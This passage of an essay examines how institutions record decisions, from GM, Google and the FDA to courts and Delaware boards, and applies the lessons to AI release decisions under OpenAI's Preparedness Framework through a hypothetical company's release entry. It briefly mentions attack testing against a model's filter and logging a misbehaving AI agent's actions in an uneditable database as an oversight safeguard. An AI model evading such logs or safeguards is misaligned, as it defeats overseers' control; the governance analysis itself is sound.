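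The board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. He wrote that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees", but that the identity of any actual decision-maker was "impenetrable" (quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*). Valukas's (2014) *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* describes some of the committees that considered changes to cars already in production, including one that brought together engineers from different vehicle systems to catch faults in one part that affected another.

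*GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the Valukas report's finding that a number of GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. Valukas called this belief an urban myth, but it discouraged note-taking as effectively as a written rule would have, and it was harder to repeal because nobody was responsible for it.

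The report also made famous the "GM nod", the habit of agreeing to a plan in a meeting with no intention of carrying it out. Aerossurance points out that the phrase came from a couple of interviews, including one with the chief executive, Mary Barra, and that the report offers no evidence it was widespread. Where the habit did exist, a record with one person's name and a date beside each action would have shown a month later that nobody had done anything.

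Valukas's law firm had worked for General Motors before, and critics questioned his independence. That is hardly a reason to doubt these findings, which don't favour the company, though it might be a reason to doubt what he said in its favour.

### The drug regulator's uncounted calls

The US Food and Drug Administration did not document all of its contacts with Biogen before it approved the company's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in June 2021. It approved the drug although none of its 11 outside advisers had voted to accept the one favourable trial as the primary evidence that it worked. The agency's own review counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges with Biogen in the year from July 2019. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, an investigation published by the staff of two congressional committees in December 2022, reports 66 calls and exchanges missing from that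 count. The staff couldn't give a true total because the agency's records were incomplete.

The agency and Biogen were also preparing a joint briefing document for those same advisers. To judge whether the agency had stayed independent, an outsider would need to see how its view had developed, and part of that happened in phone calls without notes. Frequent contact between a regulator and a company isn't improper in itself, and a missing note doesn't show that anyone said anything wrong.

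AI developers and the government bodies that test their systems could easily fall into the same habit. Engineers on both sides will want to call each other about a strange result, and they should be able to. A two-line note of each call, giving the date, who took part and anything that changed, would be enough for a later reader to count the calls. The congressional staff recommended much the same for drug companies and the regulator.

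### Messages that delete themselves

Google's internal chat system used to delete most one-to-one conversations after 24 hours. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the system permanently deleted chats at that point unless "history" was on, and history was off by default except in one kind of group room. If an employee turned history on, the system kept a one-to-one chat for 30 days.

Keeping records for only a short time is generally legal, and London Fire Brigade had a similar idea about its camera footage. But once a company knows that a lawsuit is coming, it must keep anything that might be evidence. When the games company Epic and others sued over Google's app store, Google told the employees concerned to preserve relevant chats, but left each of them to decide which chats were relevant and to switch chat history on. The federal judge held a hearing on whether this was enough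 and found that it wasn't (Donato, 2023, *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*). Google could have switched history on for all of those employees at once. Legal Dive reports that the judge saw an intention "at every level within Google to hide the ball".

After the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) referred to a widespread understanding among employees that they should discuss sensitive topics in ways that would not be preserved. It also found that employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed legal privilege to keep communications secret. The equivalent at Marsh's company would be copying Dunne into an email about Reyes's tests without wanting his advice. The separate note for legal advice in entry 31 would make this a little easier to spot, since the note ought to contain a legal question.

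It is less settled how deliberate the design was from the start. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* summarises a January 2025 motion in which a group of states alleged that a 2008 memo both mentioned significant legal matters and announced that chats would go "off the record". The states also alleged that training materials recommended such chats over email. In a separate case over Google's search business, a lawyer asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, whether he had ever tried to change the 24-hour deletion policy so that Google met its duty to preserve documents. He answered that such a change had not come to his attention and that he had not considered one, according to trial slides from the Justice Department.

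British officials were also tempted to keep discussions on their own phones out of the record. The Covid inquiry saw a message in which Ken Thomson, a senior Scottish civil servant, reminded colleagues that their chat was open to freedom of information requests and that they should know where the "clear chat" button was. Thomson and others said they put the decisions in the official record, as government policy required. That policy told staff to copy out the important points and delete the rest, which left staff to judge what was important. An official who copies out the decision and deletes the argument behind it may honestly believe he has kept the important part.

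### Paperwork that says nothing

A group can also write a great deal but tell the reader little. In 2008, some General Motors employees received training on words to avoid. According to the Valukas report, the training suggested replacing "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design".

This has some merit, because engineers do exaggerate in emails, and a lawyer can make a careless joke sound like a confession. But the word "defect" also gets a busy reader's attention, and in American car safety law it triggers a recall. Wording mattered at General Motors well before 2008. Engineers had classed stalls in moving cars as a matter of "customer satisfaction", as MPR News describes, wrongly believing that drivers could still steer. Once the problem was labelled that way, later committees discussed whether a repair was worth the money.

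The most damaging omission from General Motors' records was a new part number. In 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the ignition switch, approved a stronger version but kept the old part number. Investigators who later compared crashes across model years couldn't understand why the newer cars were doing better, because the records showed the same switch in all of them. An AI developer could leave the same gap by changing a filter or a model's weights without changing the version number.

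Empty minutes are fairly easy to spot. A sentence that could appear unchanged in the minutes of any other meeting probably tells readers little. "The committee noted the test results" fails this test, while "Reyes reported 3 successful attacks in 40 and asked for two more weeks" passes. Someone other than the author should check the minutes, because an author who knows what happened will mentally fill in the missing facts.

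### Does recording drive candour away?

Many officials would disagree with reformers and say these cases show that a stricter duty to keep records will produce emptier files, because people hold back or talk elsewhere when somebody might read the record. Senior civil servants made this complaint about the UK's Freedom of Information Act, and Tony Blair, whose government had passed it, later called himself an idiot for doing so.

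Researchers have mostly found little evidence that access laws have a chilling effect on what officials record. *In Search of the Chill* (2003), by the archivists Kerry Badgley, Margaret Dixon and Paulette Dozois, examined Canadian government files from before and after the access law of 1983 and found little sign that the law had changed what officials wrote. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover (2010) also found little evidence of a chill when they studied the effect of the UK's Freedom of Information Act on central government. Some of the officials they interviewed worried more about being found to have no record than about having one exposed. The House of Commons Justice Committee heard evidence from both sides in 2012 and could not conclude that the Act had generally chilled discussion.

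The dates also count against the officials' theory. The British right to request information began in January 2005, almost two years after the invasion of Iraq, so Blair's informal meetings before the invasion can't have been a response to such requests. Convenience, trust among a few people and impatience with committees are enough to explain them.

But Thomson's message is very direct evidence, and it mentions freedom of information by name. The findings from the studies and the scandals are probably both correct. Nobody will ever request most government files, so a study of typical files could find no change even if officials were careful about the few that mattered. Interviews can miss the practice too, since an official who avoids writing things down is unlikely to volunteer it. Evidence from scandals is biased the other way, because inquiries investigate places where something has already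 gone wrong.

The studies should also be applied to AI companies with caution. A British official could expect exemptions for policy advice and faced embarrassment at worst. Engineers at General Motors and managers at Google worried about lawsuits, in which a single sentence might cost the company a great deal of money. No comparable before-and-after study seems to exist for companies, but these two cases suggest that the fear is stronger there. The research therefore gives a developer good reason to doubt that a routine internal log will silence its staff, but much less reassurance about a log that plaintiffs can read.

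Some candour would be lost even without a record. If Reyes won't write down her doubt because Marsh would punish her for it, she probably wouldn't have pressed it very hard aloud either.

### Counting conversations that left no trace

Searching an archive won't show what was left out of it or why. A thin file might mean that people hid their discussion, held it by phone, lost the notes or never discussed the matter. Even a sudden fall in the number of written objections is ambiguous, because people may have stopped objecting or stopped writing their objections down.

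Investigators usually find a gap because some other record survived. Google's deleted chats came to light partly through messages that employees had kept. With two separate sources, investigators can even estimate how much is missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

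Suppose a company's log shows 60 conversations about releases in a year, and calendars and phone bills show 50, of which 30 are also in the log. The calendars and bills have picked up 30 of the 60 logged conversations, or half. If they pick up half of all conversations, the true total is

N ≈ (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different conversations, so about 20 left no trace in either.

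The estimate relies on the lists being independent, and here they probably wouldn't be. Someone who wants to keep a conversation out of the log will also keep it off the calendar, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. An auditor should treat 20 as close to a minimum. The estimate also counts a chat about catering the same as a decision to skip a test.

### Legal duties to create records

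Most records laws protect documents that already exist. New Zealand's Public Records Act 2005 also requires every public office to "create and maintain full and accurate records of its affairs", in line with normal, prudent business practice. This duty covers work the office contracts out, so a department can't avoid it by hiring consultants. The chief archivist oversees compliance and commissions audits of how offices keep records. The law's weak points are that "prudent" is vague and that the maximum fine for an organisation is NZ$10,000.

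In 2013 Elizabeth Denham, information commissioner for the Canadian province of British Columbia, investigated a rise in requests that the government answered by saying it had no records. She found that staff in the premier's office did most of their substantive business by talking. In 2015 she reported that political staff had been "triple deleting" emails, which meant deleting them, emptying the deleted items folder and then overriding the backup. One of them later pleaded guilty to misleading her office and paid a fine of C$2,500, but the deletion alone would not have put him in court.

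The province then passed a duty to document, which took effect in 2019. It requires the head of each government body to take reasonable steps to have a proper system for creating records of decisions. A head with a good system can therefore meet the duty even if one important decision goes unrecorded. The province gave oversight to a chief records officer inside the government. Denham's successor, Michael McEvoy, objected that an independent commissioner should have it.

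Neither law has been tested in a way that would show whether officials now record more of what they decide. Missing records are as hard to count after a reform as before it, and a better filing system could produce more documents without adding any reasons. But a duty to create records clearly changes later disputes about missing ones. In 2022 the High Court in London rejected a challenge to British ministers' use of self-deleting messages, partly because the 1958 public records law did not require them to keep everything. Under a duty to create records, the ministers would at least have had to show where the decision was written down.

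### Penalties for destroyed evidence

Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, American federal courts can punish a party that loses electronic evidence it had a duty to keep because it was in a lawsuit or could see one coming. The rule applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the evidence and it cannot be recovered from elsewhere. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The severe penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the evidence was damaging or deciding the whole case against the party, require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

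Google faced requests for such penalties in three antitrust cases, with different results. In the app store case, Judge Donato made it pay the other side's legal costs over the missing chats. He also told jurors that they could infer that the deleted messages were unfavourable to Google. Legal Dive repeats an incorrect report that he told them to assume this. The jury found for Epic on every count in under four hours. Since jurors had a month of other evidence, nobody can say how much the instruction contributed to the verdict.

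In the search case, the Justice Department asked for sanctions over the same chat settings. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had broken antitrust law, but he declined to sanction it over the chats because doing so would not have changed the result. He warned that the company might not avoid sanctions next time. In a 2025 advertising technology case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that she could rule against Google without assuming anything about the missing messages.

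So the penalty is uncertain, and courts tend to impose it when a company is losing anyway. But the cases did change behaviour. In early 2023, while Donato's decision was pending, Google began automatically saving the chats of employees who had a duty to preserve them.

The bigger limit is that Rule 37(e) applies only to evidence that once existed, and the General Motors engineers who took no notes had destroyed nothing. A company can avoid the penalty by saving everything or by writing less, and writing less is easier. Penalties for destroying evidence therefore work properly only if companies also have a duty to create records.

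### When a missing record is the offence

American brokers must keep their business communications. The Securities and Exchange Commission can fine a firm for not keeping them, without having to prove that the missing messages concealed anything. In December 2021 it fined a JPMorgan subsidiary $125 million because staff, including managers responsible for compliance, had been doing business on WhatsApp and personal phones. By late 2024 more than 100 firms had paid over $2 billion in similar cases.

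These figures can be read as a success or a failure. The requirement was decades old, and staff at many of the largest firms ignored it until the fines started. Regulators also had to find surviving messages on phones to show that others were missing. But they didn't have to reconstruct each lost conversation or wait for a customer to suffer harm. That would be a great advantage with AI releases, where serious harm may be rare or slow to appear.

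For a developer, the equivalent rule is that a release without a completed entry breaches its safety framework, whatever the outcome. The rule could also shift the burden of proof in a dispute. If Reyes says she warned Marsh and the entry's section for objections is blank, a reviewer could assume that she did unless Marsh shows otherwise. Marsh, who currently benefits from a blank, would then have her own reason to get Reyes's words into the entry.

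People will write some entries only to satisfy such a rule, and a missing record is far easier to detect than one with no substance. The rule also needs an enforcer who doesn't report to Marsh. Ward can notice on the morning of a release that entry 32 is missing, but she may not be able to stop the release.

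## What do courts and investigators do with the record afterwards?

When somebody challenges a US federal agency's decision, judges compare it with the reasons the agency gave at the time. Shareholders who sue a company's directors often use the board's minutes to show what the board never discussed. Accident investigators read similar documents to find out why something went wrong. Shareholder suits and accident inquiries usually start after a disaster, and knowing about the disaster makes it hard to judge the earlier decision fairly.

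### Holding an agency to its written reasons

Marsh's company isn't a government agency, so no court would review entry 31 the way it would review an agency's decision. But federal agencies have had to stand by their written reasons for decades, and their experience is the longest test of whether such a duty works.

The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering its reorganisation. The Commission refused to let them swap those shares for stock in the new company, saying that earlier court decisions about managers' duties required it to refuse. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, based on its experience of reorganisations, but the Court wouldn't consider it because the Commission hadn't relied on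 that argument when it made its decision.

The Court sent the case back for a new decision (a remand). The Commission reached the same result for the better reason, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The managers therefore didn't get their stock, even though they had won the leading case on written reasons.

Under this rule, Dunne couldn't defend the Friday release by arguing that criminals could have found the attack code elsewhere, unless Marsh had said so in the entry.

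An agency must also have considered the important parts of the problem. In 1981 the federal car safety regulator scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers planned to fit nearly all of these cars with automatic belts that people could detach, and the regulator doubted that these would do much good. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court pointed out that the regulator could have required airbags instead, and that its explanation never discussed that option. The next year the government brought the requirement back, though it promised to drop it if enough states required people to wear seat belts.

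A judge applying this test to entry 31 would look closely at the list of options. If Ward hadn't asked for a third option, the entry would have left out a fairly obvious one.

In the third case, the stated reason wasn't the real one. In 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Judge Jesse Furman overturned the decision, and the government appealed, arguing that courts had no authority to review it, according to Take Care's *Why SCOTUS Must Hear the Census Case on the Merits* (2019).

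In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and found his explanation contrived. Emails and memos showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had gone from department to department looking for one to request it. The Court also held that the evidence could have supported adding the question, so the decision might have survived if Ross had given an honest reason. By then the printing deadline was close, and the census went ahead without the question.

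The emails weren't in the file that the Commerce Department first gave the court. A judge who had read only Ross's official memo would have had little reason to doubt its tidy argument. Courts rarely look for motives beyond those stated in such a memo without strong signs of bad faith, so most pretexts probably survive review. Entry 31 is less likely to mislead than Ross's memo because it mentions the competitor's launch. Without that line, the entry would mislead even if every sentence in it were true.

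### When judges ask for too much

Reviewing judges can also keep asking for more analysis. The Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal rail regulator had produced an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court still faulted the regulator for writing too little about the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage.

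The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It held that the regulator didn't have to analyse the effects of separate projects, and that judges should largely defer to agencies on how much detail to include. A gap in the statement isn't enough to overturn an approval unless filling it might have changed the decision. The Court blamed strict judicial review for long delays and for increasingly long statements from agencies afraid of being sued.

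The ruling covers only environmental statements, under a law that requires agencies to study a project's consequences but lets them approve it anyway. Its last part would be awkward to apply to a technology release, because the effect of a missing study is hard to guess. Version 2.4 hadn't been tested when Marsh made her decision, so nobody could say whether a test would have changed her mind.

### What agencies do after they lose

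Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, found that after courts remanded agency decisions, the challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of cases. They were checking whether a court's ruling controls what the agency does next, as they noted nearly everyone who writes about administrative law assumes.

That is a substantial share, but it doesn't show that writing better reasons changed anyone's mind. Courts also send cases back because an agency misread the law, and agencies change course when a new president takes office.

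A newer study, *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law* (Walker and Saywell, 2021), found a higher success rate in 213 cases that appeals courts had returned to the immigration authorities. The immigrant won at least some of the relief they wanted in 50.7% of them and lost outright in 20.7%. Most of the others ended without a clear winner or were still undecided. The appeals board discussed the court's reasoning in 79% of cases, and at length in 24%. The median case took 1.6 years.

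These people were unusual, since more than nine in ten had a lawyer and courts review fewer than 2% of immigration decisions. Some benefited from the delay because they qualified to stay on other grounds while they waited. Walker and Saywell think remands matter mostly for everyone else, since an agency that has to redo its work should learn to do it properly the first time. Officials at a dozen agencies told Walker and a colleague that they responded to court rulings with new guidance and training.

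Evidence from veterans' benefits is much less encouraging. A special court reviews the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which must give written "reasons or bases" for its decisions. Ridgway and Ames (2018) report in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review* that the court sends back almost 80% of cases, four-fifths of them for inadequate reasons. In nearly half of the errors the court identified in 2016, the Board had discussed the point but not thoroughly enough.

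Of 225 issues that the court returned to the Board in early 2011, veterans eventually won 92, or 41%, which is close to Schuck and Elliott's figure. But they won 60 of those 92 because of evidence added after the court's ruling. The Board changed its answer on the existing evidence in only 32 cases, about 14% of the 225. Many veterans don't have a lawyer until they reach the court, so the extra time to build a case may have been what helped them.

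The Board doesn't seem to have learned much either. It granted between 12% and 15% of claims every year from 2005 to 2016, regardless of how many decisions the court sent back. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Congress created the court in 1988 and the Board could have improved before 2005. Board members who wanted to write adequate reasons also couldn't easily tell what the court would accept, because one judge upheld the Board on 52% of issues and another on 20%.

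When a court sends a decision back to an agency (a remand), the agency can often reach the same result by adding to its written reasons. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency should have considered costs before deciding to regulate toxic emissions from power plants. The agency reissued its decision within months, using cost figures it already had. Most of the power companies that had sued asked for the rule to stay in force in the meantime, because they had already paid for the equipment. Glicksman and Hammond (2017) describe this case in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand* and suspect that agencies have almost as much freedom after a remand as before, unless the court gives a specific order.

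Courts sometimes leave a decision in force while the agency improves its explanation. Wu and Williams object in *Remand Without Reversal* that this lets officials justify afterwards what they couldn't justify at the time. The same thing would happen at Marsh's company if a reviewer asked for a better entry but let the release continue.

Telling judges to review agency decisions more or less strictly may matter less than one would expect. *Deference Realities* (2026) found no consistent link between the legal rules on how far courts should defer to agencies and how often the agencies win. The rules may still have an effect, because people choose their cases with the rules in mind. If judges defer more, challengers may bring only their strongest cases and win as often as before.

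Agencies can also come to avoid the kinds of decisions that courts review strictly. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that after repeated defeats in court, the car safety regulator turned from writing safety rules to ordering recalls, which were easier to defend. Similarly, an AI developer that had to justify releases but not updates might start labelling new releases as updates.

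The veterans' cases suggest that a reviewer of release decisions should be careful about the reasons for sending an entry back. If the reviewer returns entry 31 because the answer to Reyes is too short, Marsh will probably write a longer one, whereas returning it because nobody has tested version 2.4 will require the company to test it.

### Board minutes as evidence against directors

Company law comes closer to Marsh's position. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose courts rarely punish directors for decisions that turn out badly. But directors can be personally liable if they made no good-faith effort to oversee a central risk to the business. Shareholders can ask for company documents before they sue, and they have used minutes to show that directors made no such effort.

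*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Tests had found contamination at its plants for years. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes, which showed no regular discussion of food safety, and the company had no board committee responsible for it. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. But Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead because contamination was among the most important risks for a company that made only ice cream.

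Two years later a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders had obtained more than 630,000 pages of company documents, which they used to argue that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board didn't regularly discuss it. The first crash was on 29 October 2018, and the board's first call about it was on 23 November, with attendance optional. Zurn allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed.

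In both cases the court treated the lack of any safety discussion in the minutes as evidence that the board had not discussed safety. If it had, the company would normally have a document showing this and would have been eager to produce it. That is a sensible inference for a large company with a secretary at every meeting, but not proof. At this early stage, judges read the facts in the shareholders' favour. Both cases then settled, for $60 million at Blue Bell and $237.5 million at Boeing, so no trial tested what the directors had said to each other.

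The standard is also easy to meet. In 2022 another Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The board had given a committee responsibility for cybersecurity, and the committee had received one briefing on it. The judge thought this might be poor oversight but wasn't bad faith. He also noted that the directors hadn't let the company break any law, whereas food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety regulations. A board's silence about a danger may therefore count less against its directors in a new industry with few such rules, even if the danger is greater.

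### What shareholders can see since 2025

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the documents shareholders can demand. Shareholders can normally get board and committee minutes, the papers that went to the board, and a few other formal records, but not emails. If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get anything else, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential.

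This gives a board a strong reason to keep minutes, because they help keep its emails from shareholders, but much less reason to keep good ones. A line in each set of minutes recording that the directors discussed safety would make it harder for a shareholder to argue that they never did, and the shareholder usually couldn't get the emails that might show how brief the discussion was. The kind of informal message that revealed Ross's pretext is now hard for a Delaware shareholder to obtain.

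A shareholder's claim also has to be about harm to the company. Someone whose computer was attacked with code from Marsh's system couldn't use this law to ask for entry 31.

### Judging a decision when everyone knows the result

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four endings had been. People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while people who had been told that the British won gave it 57%. When he told other people that the war had ended differently, they also thought the ending they were given had been more likely. In a further experiment he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but knowing it still influenced their answers.

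The same bias affects judgments of blame. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people about a city that could have paid for a precaution against flooding. Of those asked before any flood, 24% thought the city should pay for the precaution. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Warning people about hindsight made no clear difference.

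Outcome bias is the slightly different tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result reveals nothing new about what the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) told participants about a surgeon who decided to perform a heart operation with an 8% chance of killing the patient. Participants had all the relevant information the surgeon had, but they still thought his reasoning was better when the patient lived than when the patient died. When asked, they generally said that results should not matter in such judgments.

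Expert reviewers working from a case file can also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 real cases where a patient was injured. Each case had two versions, identical except for whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share who rated the care as appropriate by 31 percentage points.

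A bad result can still be evidence that a release was carelessly reviewed. Suppose a company reviews 80 of its 100 releases carefully and 20 carelessly. If 5% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones go wrong, there will be four failures of each kind. Someone who knows only that a release failed should raise their estimate that the review was careless from 20% to 50%. But if they can read a full record and see how careful the review was, they learn almost nothing more about the review from the failure. A good record doesn't stop people from being swayed by the result, but they can no longer justify it by a lack of better evidence.

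A record is most useful for correcting faulty memory. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they thought had happened. If Reyes's filter had failed in December, Marsh might sincerely remember being quite worried about it, but Entry 31 would show that she had put the chance at 10%.

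A record does less to reduce the bias itself, so a company could also hide the outcome from its reviewers. Ward could give an outside reviewer entry 31 without its last row, along with entries for releases that went well, and ask which decisions were sound. The reviewer would write down an answer before learning what happened. This would also catch careless decisions that turned out fine, which people otherwise have little reason to examine.

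Hiding the outcome from investigators wouldn't work for a disaster as famous as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They can at least go through the decision in the order it happened and ask at each point what people knew and what else they could have done. It also helps if they aren't looking for someone to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to find their causes, and federal law bars people from using its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Pilots and engineers can still lose their jobs over what it finds, but they have somewhat less to fear from explaining themselves.

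### Reasons that no court will read

Most records of a release decision will never reach a judge, and some will contain details too dangerous to publish. In *Secret Reason-Giving*, law professor Ashley Deeks (2020) studies a similar problem in national security, where officials make classified decisions that courts rarely review. Deeks argues that having to give reasons improves such decisions even when the public never sees the reasons.

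Deeks argues that secret reasons still have readers. An official may have to persuade a superior, the subordinates who will carry out a decision, other departments or a foreign ally. Superiors, and sometimes other departments, can overrule the official. Subordinates and allies usually can't, but they can work slowly, withhold help or think less of the person who wrote a bad memo. Deeks considers rival departments the toughest readers, because they know the facts and have their own reasons to object. Officials also write with later readers in mind. A future administration can open the files, and a former CIA lawyer described asking how the public would react if a plan appeared in the *Washington Post*.

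Reasons can also restrict later decisions. If a general explains in writing why he released one prisoner, colleagues who read the explanation will expect the same treatment for a similar prisoner. Drafting reasons also takes time, which makes it harder to act on impulse. Deeks claims that giving a reason improves a decision even if nobody reads it.

That last claim is doubtful. In the highway bill experiment, people who explained their attitude in a few sentences were about as partisan as those who didn't. Deeks supports her case mostly with examples and research on public reasons, and she doesn't measure whether secret decisions got better. She concedes that a small, like-minded group may accept reasons the public would reject, and that people in the military expect to follow orders without being given reasons. She also compares secret reasons with no reasons, so her argument doesn't support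 a company hiding reasons it could safely publish.

The hardest case for Deeks's view is the legal advice on interrogation that the US Justice Department wrote after the attacks of September 2001. A secret memo of August 2002 argued at length that the law banned only extreme forms of pain, comparable to that of organ failure or death. Few people could read its reasons, and those who could were mostly looking for permission. Jack Goldsmith, who in 2003 took over the office that wrote the memo, thought the reasoning was badly flawed and withdrew it in June 2004, shortly after it leaked. The written reasons eventually helped him reject them, as Deeks would predict, but interrogators had already relied on them.

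Even officials who give each other reasons may not pass them on. Deeks describes a group of government lawyers who review secret operations together. When they agree that a plan is legal but disagree about why, they may tell the people in charge only that it is legal. Those people then learn that the lawyers were unanimous, but not that their reasons differed.

Readers can also lose access to officials' reasons. Deeks later urged Congress to push back against an administration that was restricting lawmakers' classified briefings. If officials can choose who reads their reasons, they can exclude readers who ask difficult questions.

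Marsh's company has fewer independent readers than a government does. It has no rival department, and everyone who can read entry 31 either works for Marsh or has a financial stake in the release. The prospect of a leak may still make her more careful, but it could also make her write less. The best internal substitute for a rival department would be a reader who understands the tests, sees the entry before Friday and doesn't depend on Marsh for a job.

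## What must AI developers write down before they release a model?

No law required Marsh's company to write entry 31. Larger AI developers, however, must write some things down before a release, partly under their own rules and partly under laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026. Most of what they write is about risk, such as what a system can do and which safeguards it has, and much less is about the decision to release.

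Entry 31 documents the risk in its evidence, gaps and forecasts, and the decision in the options, the objection, Marsh's answer and the owner's name. A developer could publish two hundred pages on the risk without showing whether anyone involved in the decision opposed the release.

### One release under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, OpenAI defines a High and a Critical level of ability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

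Suppose Marsh's company followed these rules. Staff would first have to work out whether the framework covered version 2.4. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company, but an incremental update normally counts only if its abilities have grown significantly and unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI leaders from different departments, settles unclear cases. If the group treated version 2.4 as a minor update, the existing reports on version 2.3 would cover both versions, and nobody would have to write down that the tests were run on the older one.

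If the framework did cover version 2.4, the company would run automated tests and send the results to the group in a Capabilities Report. Like Reyes, OpenAI tests with the safeguards mostly off, to see what a determined attacker might get out of the model. It decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model may have reached a new level.

Suppose that score is 4 successful attacks in 40 attempts, a number invented for this example. Reyes's 3 in 40 falls just short. But with so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 20%, so the result doesn't show whether the model reaches the threshold. OpenAI lets the group weigh all the evidence and ask for deeper research, such as attacks by human experts, before it decides, so the group's written reasons are more informative than the score.

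A model at the High level also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations of the information. Reyes could record under limitations that nobody had tried to get round the filter.

The group then recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and suggests different conditions, such as releasing only to the 400 existing customers. But the framework doesn't require a list of options, so that option might not appear in the record unless the group had already found the original plan too risky.

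The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Either can do so without the group's participation, since OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and ask for reports, and the board can reverse it.

### Whose reasons go on file

OpenAI promises to document the reports sent to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It does not promise to keep an internal record of the chief executive's reasons, but for major releases it promises to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision", with redactions where necessary.

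So the company should explain every major release, but it writes that explanation for the public. If Marsh overruled the group, the file would contain the group's argument for waiting, and the company might explain in its public statement that the filter blocks every known attack. The framework wouldn't require her to answer the group's point about unknown attacks. A reader with both documents could notice if she hadn't, but the public would normally have only the statement.

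The group's chair makes any final decision it needs, and the framework doesn't require a record of who disagreed, so dissent could go entirely unrecorded. If Reyes sat on the group and lost the argument, the group's reasoning might include only the winning side. The group may well record dissents anyway, but NASA requires formal dissents to go into the project record, so its engineers don't have to rely on a chair choosing to record them.

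The Capabilities Report has to come before a release because the group needs it to make a recommendation. But there is no deadline for writing up the group's reasoning, so someone could do that after the release. OpenAI also doesn't have to keep the write-up for any set period.

For models at the High level, OpenAI's framework requires comprehensive records of changes to the company's systems and infrastructure, and more than one person must approve changes to the critical parts. As one safeguard against a misbehaving AI agent, it suggests logging everything the agent does in a database that nobody can edit. The framework has no similar log for the people who approve a release, probably because security auditors have long expected change records, while there is no established standard for recording the decision to release an AI model.

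### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the older Preparedness Framework, including a single incident that a model materially contributes to and that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

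Under the new framework, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. These conditions are similar to the "reopen if" line in entry 31.

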